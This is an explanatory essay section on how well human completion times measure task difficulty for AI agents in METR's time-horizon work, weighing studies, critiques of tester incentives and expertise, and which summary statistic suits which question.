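On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success rate had no significant correlation with the price of the job. This result also doesn't use measured times. METR considers price a decent substitute for hours and can't explain the lack of correlation. But clients may also pay more for urgent work or because few freelancers applied, so the result is weak evidence against human time as a predictor of a model's success.

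*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a large study of office work and other text-based tasks, is harder to dismiss. Experienced workers judged AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of task and said how long each task takes a person. When tasks were ten times as long, the share of answers that were usable without edits was only about 7 percentage points lower, from a base of 60%. The effect was not statistically significant in about half of the job families.

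In METR's formula, this is a β of about 0.08, compared with 0.6 on METR's own tasks. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the slope, but even if they had halved it, the true β would be only 0.16. METR considers human time too weak a predictor for a time horizon to mean much when more than half of the models on a benchmark have a β below 0.25.

The difference may depend on whether a longer task has more steps that all have to go right. If an agent has a 90% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake in each 15 minutes of work, it will complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 19% of four-hour tasks. This roughly describes writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. A long written report may take more hours without having more points where a mistake would ruin the whole report.

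Short tasks can also be difficult for agents, for reasons that don't affect people. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents struggled with 76% of the tasks in the group with the longest estimated human times, but also with 44% of those in the quickest group. Many of the quick tasks required an agent to react at the right moment to something on the screen, which takes a person hardly any time.

#### Estimating difficulty from AI results

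In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from which AI models had solved it, then compared these estimates with human times. The R² was 0.81 on METR's tasks. It was 0.45 on the Cybench security challenges that at least one model had solved, where the human time is how long the first team to solve the challenge took.

Liu and colleagues use the relationship to estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed. Each estimate is the time people need for METR tasks that are equally difficult for AI. This can be useful for following AI progress, but it isn't really a completion time for the untimed task. A ten-minute job that AI models nearly always fail would get an estimate of many hours.

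### Whose time defines the length of a task

A completion time also depends on the reference group, the people whose times define the length of the task. METR says top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

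Outside contractors took much longer than maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code, but the contractors' times better predicted whether AI models would succeed. Kwa and colleagues report that one issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and that the models failed all 30 attempts at it. Like the contractor, the models lacked the maintainers' knowledge of the code, so the contractor's time was a better guide to how difficult the issue was for them.

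#### Would better-motivated people be much faster?

METR's times may be too long even for outsiders. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued in January 2026 that METR's pay gave people a reason to work slowly. They earned $50–100 an hour, so they made more by taking longer, and only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. Many also worked outside their specialty. Witkin thinks that suitable experts would reduce the times for long tasks by a larger factor than the times for short ones. If so, AI progress would be slower than METR's trend.

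The argument that hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly is weaker than it looks. The speed bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, so someone earning $100 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average could get a $400 bonus. An extra hour brought in $100, so going slower paid off only if it reduced the chance of the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. If other tasks were available, that hour would have earned $100 anyway. Kwa and colleagues also observed people giving up early to move on to other tasks, which is the opposite of stretching out the work.

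The argument about expertise is stronger, but only a large effect would change the long-run trend. Suppose better-motivated people with the right skills took half as long on 16-hour tasks and the same time on one-minute tasks, with the reduction for tasks in between interpolated on a log scale. A doubling time of 7 months would become 7.8 months. If they were five times as fast on the 16-hour tasks, it would become about 9 months. This agrees with METR's view that errors related to task length hardly matter when lengths span a factor of 10,000.

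The reduction would affect estimates of recent progress more. If all of it occurred between one hour and 16 hours, the four doublings in that range would become three, and a doubling time of 4 months would become 5.3 months. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has similarly argued that because most of the longer tasks have estimated times, a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

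On the other hand, the missing failures and the eight-hour limit can make long tasks look too short. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises this objection too, but it also supports Witkin by giving a reason to distrust the estimated times. One estimate relied mainly on a tester's reported hours, and both the tester and the contributor were paid more if that number was higher. Because there are biases in both directions, nobody can say whether the long tasks are longer or shorter than their labels.

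Some readers replied to Witkin that METR had found similar trends in other fields. In a comment on Transformer, the site that published the essay, Witkin answered that annotators had guessed many of the human completion times used for those trends. That is true, so those trends are weaker support than they seem.

### Matching the number to the question

The right summary depends on what someone wants to know, and so does the choice of people to time.

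| Question | People to time | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| How many paid hours could an agent save? | Those who would otherwise do the work | Arithmetic mean, plus the time spent on failed attempts |
| How demanding is the task for a typical professional? | Professionals new to the project | Geometric mean, reported with the success rate |
| How fast could an expert do it? | Specialists who know the tools | A low percentile, such as the 10th |
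| Will it be finished by a deadline? | Those who would face the deadline | Share of all attempts that succeed in time |

Estimates of labour costs can depend more on whose times are used than on which average is taken. If an agent fixes a small issue in METR's code, METR saves the five minutes its maintainer would have needed, not the 93 minutes a contractor would have. Someone also has to check the result, which took maintainers 3.5 minutes per attempt on average in the experiment by Kwa and colleagues. An agent that succeeded half the time on five-minute issues would save 2.5 minutes of work per attempt but require 3.5 minutes of review. Small issues are quicker to review than average, so the loss might be smaller or disappear, but the agent would still save very little time on a task that takes an outsider more than an hour.

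Researchers can also measure how difficult a task is for AI directly, by having several models attempt it. METR itself calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty to AI models. Human time is still useful for describing the result, because "succeeds on half of the tasks that take a contractor two hours" is easier to understand than an ability score of 1.3.
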